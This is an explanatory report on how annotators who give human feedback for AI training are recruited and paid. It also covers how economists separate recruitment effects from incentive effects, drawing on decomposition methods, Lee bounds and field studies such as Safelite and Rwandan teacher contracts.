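# Separating recruitment effects from incentive effects in human feedback for AI training

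## Who gives feedback to AI systems, and how they are recruited and rewarded

Human feedback is what people tell the developers of an AI system about its answers, so that the developers can train or test it. A person may pick the better of two answers to the same question (a comparison), score a single answer (a rating), write a good answer for the system to imitate (a demonstration), or explain what is wrong with an answer (a critique). More recently, developers have also paid people to write grading rubrics, which list the points that a good answer to a particular question must contain. An annotator is anyone who does this kind of work, paid or not. A pool is the set of annotators whom a developer reaches through one channel and on one set of terms.

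Some pools of people give better feedback than others. Part of the difference may be a recruitment effect, meaning that the pools contain different people, either because different people applied or because the organiser chose differently among them. Another part may be an incentive effect, meaning that the same people would work better or worse if they were rewarded on different terms. A developer who confuses the two may raise pay when the problem was the choice of people, or run an expensive search for experts when the existing workers would have done well with more time and better pay.

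### How comparisons train a model

Comparisons are the most widely studied kind of feedback, and a collection of them goes by the name of preference data. Developers usually fit a reward model to it first. This is a second AI model that takes in a question and an answer and puts out a number, which should be higher for answers that people tend to prefer. As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out, a common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into a probability that a person prefers A:

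exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that an annotator chooses answer A over answer B is 50 percent if their scores are equal and about 73 percent if A scores one point higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. The reward model then scores new answers from the AI system, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the system directly on the pairs. In their standard form, both methods treat careless choices the same as considered ones.

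### The four pools

Open crowd platforms, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, are websites where members of the public register and choose small tasks from a list. Clients can use filters to restrict who takes part. For an annotation experiment on Prolific, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) admitted only people in the United States or Britain who had English as a first language, some college education and an approval rating of at least 95 percent, meaning that earlier clients had accepted nearly all their work. It also used test questions taken from examples on which annotators had agreed strongly in an earlier round. Some developers have been less selective. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers collect human feedback, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, initially hired mainly US workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification,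 favoured those who completed the most work, and did not filter on agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

Crowd workers normally earn a piece rate, a fixed sum per task, sometimes with a bonus. Prolific requires pay of at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12, calculated from the median time participants take. Someone who hurries therefore earns more per hour than someone who takes care, unless the client rejects the hurried work or pays a bonus for accuracy. Prolific allows no other kind of reward, such as vouchers, prizes or lotteries (*Can researchers offer gift cards or vouchers as payment?*).

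Large developers also buy feedback through vendors, companies that hire and supervise annotators on a client's behalf. These annotators typically answer a job advertisement and sign on as employees or independent contractors, often with a subcontractor of the vendor. They mostly receive an hourly wage. AWU-CWA, a union of Google staff and contractors, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour. Part-time employees reported $14.60, independent contractors $20.50 and full-time employees $21. The organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with a grievance may be over-represented, and the figures may not hold for the trade as a whole. Pay elsewhere can be far lower. Just Tech, a publication of the US Social Science Research Council, reports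 pay of less than $2 an hour for data workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

The wage in the contract also overstates what many of these people earn. Two-thirds of the respondents to the US survey spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30 percent received anything for time without tasks. A person with the median 29 paid hours at $15 who waits another eight hours unpaid makes under $12 an hour. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, say that training and meetings there are mostly unpaid, and some put their real rate at $4 or $5. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some workers at Mindrift, a similar platform, wait weeks or months for a first task, and that Mindrift pays per accurately completed task. This is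 a form of performance-based payment, meaning pay that depends on the measured quality of the work. It therefore helps to separate the advertised terms (what people are promised when they decide to join), which can affect who joins, from the experienced terms (what they actually work under), which can affect how they work and whether they stay.

The third pool consists of credentialed experts, such as lawyers, doctors, physicists, programmers and others with a degree, a licence or a career in the relevant subject. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing recruit them for AI laboratories. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor applicants fill in a form and then do an interview with an AI system. The interview is tailored to their field, and staff review it afterwards. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*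 (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows one recruit, a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up led her to a Mercor page where she had to do an interview with an AI system, and she closed the tab. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received a message inviting her to apply to Mercor. This time she did the interview, and she later accepted an offer that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. The project stopped two days after she started. She had 45 minutes between signing the contract for her next project and the induction call.

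Rates for experts vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes recruiters offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Median advertised rates are lower. AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board, tracks the public listings of dozens of platforms. Its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* put the median advertised rate for all AI training work at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, across 3,262 listings. A notice on the same board for a *Social Work & Community Services Professional (Domain Expert)* gave a median of $80 for law, medicine and finance, with a typical range of $50 to $170.

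Pay also varies widely by platform. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, compares roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate runs from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Some of that spread must reflect different jobs, since the category could include both bookkeepers and surgeons. Advertised rates also do not show how many hours of work an applicant gets.

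The fourth pool consists of volunteers and ordinary users, who can take part with almost no effort. Chatbot users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or pick between two drafts, and visitors to public comparison sites put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They are seldom paid, and Just Tech notes that users who check the output of AI systems usually do it for free. Their reward is access to the system, a better answer next time, or the satisfaction of helping or of being right. Public contests to break a model's safeguards fall between this pool and the paid ones, because anyone may enter but only the winners receive a prize. *The Wizard of Incentive* (Macsim, 2026) describes crowdsourcing as mainly voluntary until marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk introduced payment.

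The pools overlap. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30 percent of the participants on Prolific, so a developer who recruits there may reach crowd workers or specialists, depending on the filters and the pay rate.

### What people still judge in 2026

AI systems now train on feedback from software and AI models as well as from human annotators. Software checks code by running tests, and it checks answers to many mathematical problems by comparing them with the correct ones. Developers also use one model to compare or grade another's answers, often according to principles or rubrics that people wrote.

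Most professional work has no such test. Evaluating a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy takes judgment, and 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for it. Each set of criteria, or rubric, can be used to grade many answers, so a mistake in one affects more than a mistake in a single comparison does. In Katya's first project, which was of this type, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, then ideal answers, then the list of criteria, spending several hours on each task.

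People also still do the older kinds of work. In its documentation for Claude 3, quoted in *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic lists choosing preferred outputs, evaluating outputs against a broad range of criteria, and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke a model into unsafe behaviour. The company included a similar statement with Claude 4. People also label data for checking automatic judges. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on reward models, used annotators hired under contract to label data only for evaluation and testing. Demand for human workers continues, with 4,968 open roles on the job board on 5 December 2026.

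### What "quality" means

To say that one pool is better than another, somebody has to choose a measure, and there are at least five in use.

- Accuracy on gold questions, which are items with a known answer that the organiser mixes into the work. This is the cleanest measure where it applies. It applies poorly to preference data, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, two annotators can legitimately prefer different answers and there is then no true label to compare them with.
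- Agreement, either with an expert's judgment of the same item or with other annotators. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, three people labelled each sample, and the researchers settled disagreements by review and fixed rules. High agreement may mean that everyone is careful. It may also mean that everyone shares the same wrong idea.
- Consistency, meaning that a person gives the same judgment when the same item comes round again. Liu and colleagues propose this check for preference work because it needs no right answer. Its weakness is easy to see: an annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.
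- The effect on the trained model. This is what the developer is paying for in the end, but a model trains on the mixed work of many people, and its performance comes late and says very little about any one of them.
- Coverage of differing views, or how far the pool includes the range of judgments that exist among the people whom the system will serve. Of the annotators in Anthropic's early work, all lived in the United States, 68 percent were White and over 70 percent had an undergraduate or master's education. A pool like that could do well on the other four measures and still leave out most of the world.

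The measures can conflict. For example, dropping every annotator who disagrees with the majority will raise agreement but reduce coverage. It can also be unclear why a score is low. Liu and colleagues cite reports that more than 20 percent of the labels in many preference datasets are noise, and name exhaustion and lack of expertise as reasons for poor annotation. Better terms might reduce exhaustion, but addressing a lack of expertise requires training or different people.

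### Why a gap between pools is hard to read

Pools tend to differ in several ways at once. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutoring systems, the researchers paid six undergraduates $5 an hour, three doctoral students $15 and 24 Prolific workers $10. Pay did not rise with training, since the undergraduates needed two years of coursework in the subject but earned half as much as the Prolific workers. The groups also worked at different stages of the project, so a difference in their results could come from the people, the pay or the task.

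Macsim observes that studies of crowd work often describe payment vaguely or leave it out, even where it probably influenced the results. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of how language-technology papers report their annotators, distinguishes papers that state how much annotators were paid from those that say only that they were paid. Without the amount, readers cannot separate recruitment effects from incentive effects.

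Suppose a developer reports everything about a study in which lawyers paid $100 an hour and crowd workers paid $10 an hour judge the same thousand comparisons of legal advice. The lawyers' choices match those of a senior panel far more often. They may have done better because they know the law, or because the crowd workers skimmed and would have read every clause for $100. The high rate may also have drawn unusually conscientious lawyers, while $50 would have drawn a weaker group with the same licences. The study can't show whether expertise or pay made the difference, because each group was offered only one rate.

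## How a quality gap between two pools divides into recruitment and incentive effects

Separating recruitment effects from incentive effects takes four results, and the study of lawyers and crowd workers had only two. Q(r, w) is the mean quality of work from people recruited with offer r and working under reward w, where r and w can each be 0 or 1.

In an invented example, a developer compares volunteers (r = 0) with crowd workers (r = 1) by their accuracy on gold questions, out of 100. The crowd workers joined for a flat fee, which they keep however well they do, so the fee belongs to the terms that recruited them. The reward that varies is a bonus for accurate work, with w = 0 for no bonus and w = 1 for a bonus. If the developer could try both groups under both rewards, the scores would be these:

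| | No bonus (w = 0) | Bonus (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers (r = 0) | 80 | 82 |
| Crowd workers (r = 1) | 70 | 78 |

An ordinary comparison of pools covers only two of the four cells: unpaid volunteers, Q(0,0), and crowd workers with their bonus, Q(1,1). The developer sees 80 and 78, a gap of −2. Nobody has offered the volunteers a bonus or asked the crowd workers to do without one, so the other two numbers are missing. If the developer knew Q(0,1), the score of volunteers with a bonus, the gap would divide exactly:

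Q(1,1) − Q(0,0) = [Q(1,1) − Q(0,1)] + [Q(0,1) − Q(0,0)]

−2 = (78 − 82) + (82 − 80) = −4 + 2

The −4 is the recruitment effect when everyone has a bonus, and the +2 is the incentive effect on volunteers. But the developer could equally well go by way of Q(1,0), the score of crowd workers without a bonus:

Q(1,1) − Q(0,0) = [Q(1,0) − Q(0,0)] + [Q(1,1) − Q(1,0)]

−2 = (70 − 80) + (78 − 70) = −10 + 8

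This is just as valid, and now the recruitment effect is −10 and the incentive effect +8.

### Why the two orders disagree

The bonus raises the crowd workers' scores by 8 points and the volunteers' by only 2. The volunteers lead by 10 points when nobody gets a bonus and by 4 when everybody does. The difference in both cases is 6 points, which is the interaction between recruitment and reward. Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, recommends reporting it as a separate term. Starting from the unpaid volunteers, switching only to crowd workers changes the score by −10, adding only the bonus changes it by +2, and the interaction adds 6, for a total of −2.

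Biewen proves that the order is irrelevant only when there is no interaction, and gives an example where it mattered greatly. After reunification in 1990, unemployment in East Germany rose sharply, and so did the income gap between people with and without work. Adding the higher unemployment to the 1990 income structure hardly changes the distribution of incomes, because the unemployed were not much poorer than everyone else at the time, but adding it to the later income structure has an extreme effect.

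A common solution is to average the results from the two orders, which in the example gives −7 for recruitment and +5 for incentives. Economists call this the Shapley decomposition, after a similar calculation in game theory. As Biewen points out, averaging conceals the interaction. Suppose volunteers would instead score 85 with a bonus and crowd workers 73 without one, with the other two scores unchanged. The gap would still be −2 and the averages −7 and +5, but there would be no interaction, and a bonus would improve the volunteers' work by 5 points. In the original example, a bonus would improve it by only 2 points, so a developer who relied on the average and paid the volunteers a bonus would get less than half the expected improvement.

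The practical decision a developer faces often determines which order to use. A developer who has volunteers and is thinking of paying them a bonus needs the +2. One who wants to stop paying the crowd workers' bonus needs the 8, taken as a loss. One who has already budgeted for a bonus and only has to choose whom to recruit needs the −4. The general question of how much of the gap is "due to the people" has no single answer. Even the sign of the recruitment effect can depend on the order. If crowd workers scored 84 with the bonus, they would be better recruits than the volunteers when both groups received it, but much worse when neither did.

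In the example, the gap is only −2 because a large disadvantage in recruitment and a large gain from the bonus almost cancel. A developer who saw only the gap might wrongly conclude that the two pools are interchangeable and that pay makes little difference. Two pools of similar people for whom bonuses do nothing could also produce a gap of −2, so a developer can't distinguish the two situations from the observed gap alone.

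### The two-stage design

An experiment can fill the missing cells. In a two-stage design, the organiser first randomises the advertised terms and then, among the people who have joined, separately randomises the experienced terms. Suppose a developer writes two advertisements for the same annotation work. One offers a flat $20 an hour and the other $16 an hour plus up to $8 for accuracy. The developer assigns the advertisements at random to different regions, weeks or mailing lists, since people who saw both could simply choose between them. Everyone who applies takes the same admission test. Once the successful applicants have accepted, the developer draws lots again to decide who will actually work for flat pay and who for performance-based pay. With 0 for flat pay and 1 for performance-based pay, the four groups are:

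- Q(0,0): people who answered the flat-pay advertisement and work for flat pay, as they expected.
- Q(0,1): people who answered the flat-pay advertisement and now find that accuracy affects their pay.
- Q(1,0): people whom performance-based pay attracted, but who now earn the same whatever their accuracy.
- Q(1,1): people whom performance-based pay attracted and who work for it.

The recruitment effect is Q(1,0) − Q(0,0) when everyone works for flat pay and Q(1,1) − Q(0,1) when everyone works for performance-based pay. The incentive effect also has two versions, one for each set of recruits. If the two versions of either effect differ, the difference is the interaction between recruitment and incentives.

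The idea comes from research on lending. A borrower who accepts a high interest rate may already be a bad risk, or the high rate may reduce the borrower's incentive to work to repay. Economists call these problems hidden information and hidden action, and a bank's records of defaults at different rates mix the two. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated them in an experiment with a South African company that made small loans, typically at 200 percent a year. The company mailed offers to 57,533 former clients, each with a randomly chosen interest rate, and 5,028 applied. Loan officers decided whom to approve, and for how much, without regard to the experimental rates. After these decisions, a computer revealed the contract rate, also chosen at random, which was lower than the offer in 41 percent of cases. When the paperwork was finished, 47 percent of clients learned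 that they would keep the same rate on later loans for a year if they repaid on time.

Borrowers with the same contract but different offer rates therefore differed only in how the lender had attracted them, while those with the same offer rate but different contracts differed only in their reasons to repay. Among the 4,348 borrowers, Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of hidden action. The promise of a low rate on future loans cut default by 13 to 21 percent of its average level. The evidence for an effect of the current loan's rate was much weaker, with only one of eight estimates even marginally significant. Hidden information would show up as an effect of the offer rate. All eight estimates of that effect suggested that higher rates attracted worse borrowers, but none was significant.

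Two limits of the study carry over to annotation. First, the lender could lower a rate after the client had accepted it but could not raise it, so nobody who accepted a low rate was charged a high one. The study therefore had only three of the four combinations of offered and charged rates, enough to calculate the recruitment and incentive effects in one order but not in the other, and not enough to measure their interaction. An employer who will improve on the advertised terms but never worsen them has the same problem. Second, the effect of the offered rate combines two kinds of "hidden information", because a high rate may attract people who are riskier by nature or people who already expect to make less effort. Performance-based pay may similarly attract people who are better annotators or people who work harder than others when money depends on it. Both belong to the recruitment effect,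 but an employer who later switches to flat pay will keep only the benefit of the better annotators.

### What the design assumes

The change of terms has to be a surprise. If applicants suspect that the advertised pay may not be the real pay, they decide based on a mixture of the two, and the advertisements no longer attract different people. Karlan and Zinman checked for this and found that neither the clients' decisions to apply nor the officers' decisions to approve were related to the rates still to be revealed, and that no approved client turned the loan down. The surprise would be hard to keep among annotators who share information online, and an organiser can probably use it only once on the same platform.

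Nobody should be worse off for having joined, partly because promises should be kept and partly because people who feel cheated may leave or stop caring. In the annotation example, the developer could add $4 an hour to everybody's pay. Someone who had hoped for the maximum of $24 under performance-based pay but is moved to the flat rate then gets $24. Someone who was promised a flat $20 but is moved to performance-based pay gets at least $20. All four groups have to receive the extra money, including those whose terms stay the same, or it would become another difference between them. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) protected newly hired Rwandan teachers with a similar payment in *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*.

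This design requires that few people quit after learning their terms. If a tenth of one group quits and nobody leaves the others, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, which defeats the purpose of the second random assignment.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the surprise does not itself change effort. People who get a better deal than they expected may treat it as a gift and repay it with extra care, at least for a while. Experiments on unexpected raises help show how large this response is. The previous safeguard makes this problem worse, because the only sure way to spare everyone a loss is to give people more than they expected. Karlan and Zinman's loan officers had instructions to present a lower rate as simply the one the computer had set, without mentioning a promotion.

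Suppose that, in the example of the volunteers and the crowd workers, any unexpected change of terms raises scores by 3 points. Volunteers who unexpectedly receive a bonus then score 85 instead of 82, and crowd workers who unexpectedly lose theirs score 73 instead of 70. The interaction of 6 disappears from the data, even though the people haven't changed. The averages of the two orders stay at −7 and +5 because the errors cancel, which is a reason to report the averages alongside the separate figures. But the errors cancel only if both surprises have the same effect. If the unexpected bonus adds 3 points and the unexpected loss adds nothing, the averages become −8.5 and +6.5.

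This makes a measured interaction hard to interpret. Leaver and colleagues used an interaction term to look for surprise effects and to see whether performance-based pay attracts people who respond to it more strongly. A result near zero suggests that neither is present, but it could also come from two effects that offset each other. Following people for longer may help, since a surprise should wear off while a difference between people may persist.

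### Weaker substitutes

Most organisers will not run a two-stage experiment, and there are cheaper methods that recover part of the answer.

The simplest way to fill the missing cell, Q(1,0), is to follow the same workers through a change in pay, as Edward Lazear did in a study of a company that moved from hourly wages to piece rates. Here, that means comparing each crowd worker's accuracy before and after a bonus begins. In the example this gives an incentive effect of 8, and subtracting it from the gap of −2 leaves −10 for recruitment. This decomposes the gap in only one order, and it doesn't show how volunteers would respond to a bonus.

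The before-and-after comparison also depends on nothing else having changed. Annotators improve with practice, guidelines get clearer, and the AI answers they judge become harder to tell apart. If practice alone would have added 3 points over the same weeks, the bonus would appear to have added 11 points when it added only 8. A group whose pay stays the same would reveal the error, provided the organiser chose at random who got the bonus first. The comparison also has to use the same people before and after, because otherwise the averages include people who left or joined because of the change.

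#### Adjusting for measured traits

An analyst who has only the two observed cells may try to adjust statistically for differences between the pools. The method goes back to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 divided the difference between two groups' rates into a part due to their composition and a part due to different rates among similar people. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that her calculation is a special case of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a regression method economists have used since 1973. The decomposition estimates how strongly each measured trait is associated with the outcome and multiplies that estimate by the difference in the trait's average between the groups. The sum of these products is the "explained" part of the gap, and the rest is "unexplained".

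The unexplained part of the gap can contain recruitment effects as well as incentive effects. Suppose that 60 percent of the unpaid volunteers and 40 percent of the crowd workers with a bonus have a relevant degree. People with a degree score 5 points higher than people without one among the volunteers, and 10 points higher among the crowd workers. With the volunteers' figure, the difference in degrees explains −1 of the −2 gap. With the crowd workers' figure, it explains the whole gap, and the bonus appears to do nothing, though it actually raises the crowd workers' scores by 8 points. The volunteers' advantage came mostly from something the analyst had no measure of, such as interest in the work, so it went into the unexplained part and cancelled the benefit of the bonus.

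Better data on traits would reduce this problem, but analysts would still have to choose an order. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) tests how often that choice reverses a conclusion, using data on the deaths of men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. With women as the reference group, differences in condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference group, they explained −0.7 points, which would suggest that the men arrived in slightly better condition, but this estimate could not be distinguished from zero.

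Quintero and colleagues tested the decomposition on 139 subsets of the data. At least one part changed sign between the two orders in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a large pretrained model. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so the typical reversal involves a small or uncertain effect. They advise always reporting both orders and warn against averaging them, because the average of a positive and a negative figure hides the disagreement.

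#### Bounds for unequal participation

Sometimes an organiser randomises the advertised terms but not the experienced ones. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 invitations that promise a bonus and 1,000 that do not, and pays people what their invitation said. Ninety people join with the bonus and 72 without it. Average quality scores are 82 with the bonus and 80 without it, but the extra 18 people may be better or worse than the rest, so the 2-point difference combines recruitment and incentive effects.

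Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to limit the damage, now known as Lee bounds. It assumes that the bonus only ever adds participants, so that everyone who would join without it would also join with it. The share of the larger group who came because of the bonus is then

p = (90 − 72) / 90 = 20 percent

Nobody knows which 18 people these are. If they were the worst 18, dropping them leaves the highest average that the other 72 could have. If they were the best 18, dropping them leaves the lowest. If the worst 18 average 62 and the best 18 average 98, the remaining 72 average 87 in the first case and 78 in the second. The group without a bonus averaged 80, so the incentive effect lies between −2 and +7, before allowing for chance. This range applies only to people who would join with or without the bonus. The method gives no estimate for those who joined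 because of it.

The width of the bounds depends largely on how far the two participation rates differ. Lee applied them to a randomised trial of the Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, in which wages could be compared only among people who had found work. Ninety weeks into the trial, wages were missing for 54 percent of people, yet the bounds on the programme's effect were 4.2 and 4.3 percent, because Lee had to trim almost nobody. At the end of the four years, the bounds without Lee's assumption about participation were −75 and +80 percent. If a bonus doubled the number of annotators, the developer would have to trim half of the larger pool, and the bounds would probably be too wide to be useful.

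The assumption may fail because a bonus can attract some people and put off others, such as volunteers who dislike being paid for accuracy. Participation data alone can't rule this out. Semenova (2020), in *Better Lee Bounds*, found that the assumption did not hold even for the Job Corps, and replaced it with a weaker one that allows participation to rise for some people and fall for others, depending on their measured characteristics. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on working with AI, trimmed 23.7 percent of the control group for one task and 29.3 percent for another. The bounds for the first task were −7.01 and −3.34, so the estimated effect was negative even in the most favourable case. The bounds for the second were −1.58 and +1.90, and the paper advises extra caution there because the assumption about participation is less clear-cut.

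Lee bounds also require a randomised offer, so they are not valid for comparing existing volunteers with existing crowd workers, whose invitations were not assigned at random.

### Who applies, who gets in and who stays

The recruitment effect has two parts. Self-selection is people's decision to join or stay away, given the offer they see. Screening is the organiser's choice among those who apply. In the example, the crowd workers scored 10 points below the volunteers when nobody had a bonus. Suppose the developer accepted every volunteer but tested the crowd workers, and that without the test the crowd applicants would have averaged 64 instead of 70. Self-selection then accounts for −16 points and screening for +6. To measure the two parts separately, the developer would have to admit a random sample of the applicants who failed the test and see how they scored, because the scores of those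 who passed are not enough.

If better pay draws twice as many applicants, the organiser can be choosier, so the pool can improve even if the average applicant is no better than before. To isolate self-selection, an experiment therefore has to keep the admission standard the same under every advertisement. The South African lender did this by having its officers judge each application as if the client were paying the normal rate.

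A third channel is the retention effect, the change in a pool's quality caused by who leaves after work has begun. If 100 annotators average 78 and the 20 who leave average 68, the remaining 80 average 80.5, although nobody has improved. The average can instead fall when annotators aren't paid for time spent waiting for tasks, because those with the best alternatives may leave first.

In a two-stage experiment, the terms people experience can affect who stays as well as how hard they work, so comparing only those who remain at the end counts retention as part of the incentive effect. An organiser can separate the two by scoring everyone on a first batch of work, before many have had time to leave, and recording who drops out afterwards. The change in the pool's average score is then the average improvement of those who stayed, plus the difference between their average first score and that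 of the whole group.

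## Workplace studies that measure both effects

The best-known figures on how a productivity gain divides between recruitment and incentives come from Safelite Glass Corporation, an American company that installs car windscreens. Under new managers, Safelite gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed about 3,000 workers over 19 months and found that output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the gain came from the same people installing more glass, and the rest from changes in who worked there.

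### Why abler workers prefer piece rates

The model behind the study, which Lazear (1996) set out in a working paper of the same title, predicts both effects. A worker of ability A who produces e units of output is left with

income − C(e)/A

where C(e) is the cost of the effort, expressed in money. Each extra unit takes more effort than the one before, and ability makes every unit cheaper.

When workers earn an hourly wage, the company sets a minimum output and dismisses those who keep falling below it. Producing more earns them nothing extra, so everyone produces exactly the minimum. More able workers find the job easier, but other employers may pay them according to their ability, and the most able leave for those jobs. Safelite's new scheme paid each worker the greater of their piece-rate earnings and roughly the old wage.

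Suppose C(e) = e²/2, the wage is $10 an hour and the minimum is 4 units an hour. A slower installer (A = 1) bears an effort cost of $8 and is left with $2. A faster installer (A = 2) would bear a cost of $4 and be left with $6, but turns the job down because another employer's offer would leave $8. The company then switches to paying $4 a unit minus a fixed $6, while still guaranteeing $10. The slower installer still does best at 4 units, which pay $10. The faster one does best at 8 units, which pay $26 and cost $16 in effort. That leaves $10, so the faster installer now takes the job.

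The guarantee is part of why average ability rises. It gives the least able workers the same deal as before, so nobody less able joins, while the piece rate attracts more able people. If even the slowest existing workers preferred the piece rate to the guarantee, the scheme might also attract people slower than any of them, and the average could fall. Crowd platforms pay by the task with no guarantee, so by the same logic they should attract quick annotators, who are not necessarily accurate.

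In this model, more able recruits would produce the same 4 units as everyone else on an hourly wage, so the recruitment effect is zero at flat pay and large at piece rates. Annotation is different, because a lawyer paid a flat fee still knows more law than a layperson.

### What the Safelite figures leave open

Lazear separated the recruitment effect from the incentive effect with worker fixed effects, a regression technique that gives each worker a separate baseline. This estimates the incentive effect by comparing the output of people who worked under both pay systems with their own earlier output.

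The other half of the gain may combine a recruitment effect and a retention effect. Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *The Role of Career and Wage Incentives in Labor Productivity*, call it a selection effect. Lazear attributes it to the hiring of more productive people and possibly also to fewer departures among the best existing workers.

The new pay system followed a change of management, and new managers may do other things that raise output. The company introduced the system gradually, which helps because it allows comparisons in the same month between workers on the old and new systems. But the company decided when each worker switched instead of assigning the new pay at random. Lazear concluded that none of the gain was a Hawthorne effect, a burst of effort that can follow any change people notice.

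A workforce takes time to change after a company introduces a new pay scheme, as Dohmen and Falk (2011) point out in *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*. Ending a study early will therefore underestimate the recruitment effect, but extending it will let more of the other changes in the company affect the results.

The biggest reservation about applying the Safelite results to annotation is that the work is different. Installing glass is effort-responsive, meaning that the same person does better by trying harder, and an employer can easily count the results. Some annotation is effort-responsive too, but nobody can count correct preference judgments the way Safelite counted windscreens. Lazear concluded that the method of payment matters, not that piece rates are good in general. Companies may keep hourly wages because monitoring output would cost too much or because hourly wages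 get them better quality. A developer therefore has no reason to expect a gain near 44 percent from paying annotators by results, but splitting any gain about equally between incentive and recruitment effects is a useful starting point.

### The Rwandan teacher experiment

Leaver and colleagues used the two-stage design on real public-sector jobs, where quality is much harder to measure than at Safelite. They worked with the Rwandan government to recruit upper-primary teachers for the 2016 school year, in six districts that accounted for over 60 percent of the country's planned hiring. Candidates needed a teaching diploma in one of three groups of subjects, so each combination of district and subject group formed a separate labour market, for a total of 18.

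There were two contracts, each offering a bonus on top of the normal salary in 2016 and again in 2017:

- The performance contract paid 100,000 Rwandan francs (about $136, or 15 percent of a year's salary) to the top fifth of teachers in each district. Half of a teacher's score came from what pupils learned. The other half came from attendance, lesson plans and the quality of teaching that an inspector observed on unannounced visits.
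- The fixed contract paid 20,000 francs to everyone. A teacher with an average chance of reaching the top fifth could expect the same amount from the performance contract.

The researchers randomly assigned seven markets to advertisements for the performance contract and seven to advertisements for the fixed one. The other four got a mixture because of a logistical problem, so the researchers treated them as a separate group. They advertised the terms on radio, on posters, at job fairs and through graduates' WhatsApp groups, and the districts received 2,184 applications from 1,424 people.

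After the new teachers had started work, a second draw assigned the 164 schools that had hired them, 85 to the performance contract and 79 to the fixed one. Existing upper-primary teachers in each school moved to the same contract. Every recruit also got 80,000 francs for staying to the end of the year. With this bonus, a recruit who had hoped to win 100,000 francs but was assigned the fixed contract could still collect 100,000, and one who had expected a fixed 20,000 but was assigned the performance contract was sure of at least 80,000. No recruit objected to the new contract or turned it down.

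#### Who applied

The performance advertisements made no visible difference to applicants' skill. Applicants' diploma results, on a scale from 0 to 1, had almost the same distribution under both advertisements, and Leaver and colleagues could rule out an average shift of more than 0.02 in either direction. They also gave recruits five minutes to mark a pupil's exam answers as right or wrong, a task that resembles annotation. Recruits from the performance markets did slightly worse, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

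A difference did appear in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money. Each teacher received 2,000 francs and could keep the money or spend any part of it on notebooks and pens for pupils at the school. Recruits who had answered the performance advertisements gave away about 10 percentage points less of the money. This matches critics' fear that performance pay attracts people who are in the job for the money.

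But their pupils learned at least as much. Leaver and colleagues found hardly any relationship between how much a teacher gave away in the game and how much that teacher's pupils later learned.

#### How much the pupils learned

The results below are in standard deviations of pupils' test scores, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. A gain of 0.2 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

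| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment effect | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.16) | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| Incentive effect | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.21) |

In the second year the two effects add up to 0.20, and incentives account for four fifths of that. This share is very uncertain, because the interval for the recruitment effect runs from a small loss to a gain as large as the incentive effect. Recruitment may therefore have contributed anywhere from nothing to half of the total.

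One reason is the small number of markets. The study had over 150,000 test results, but all the teachers in a market had seen the same advertisements. If the seven performance markets happened to have better teachers anyway, testing more pupils would not reveal it. Leaver and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty by repeatedly simulating a new assignment of advertisements to the 18 markets and recalculating the difference. About three in ten of these reassignments produced, by chance, a recruitment effect at least as large as the real one in year 2. The year 2 interval for the incentive effect is slightly wider, but the effect is large enough that the interval excludes zero. A developer who advertises in only a handful of regions will likewise find a small recruitment effect hard to detect, however many labels the annotators produce.

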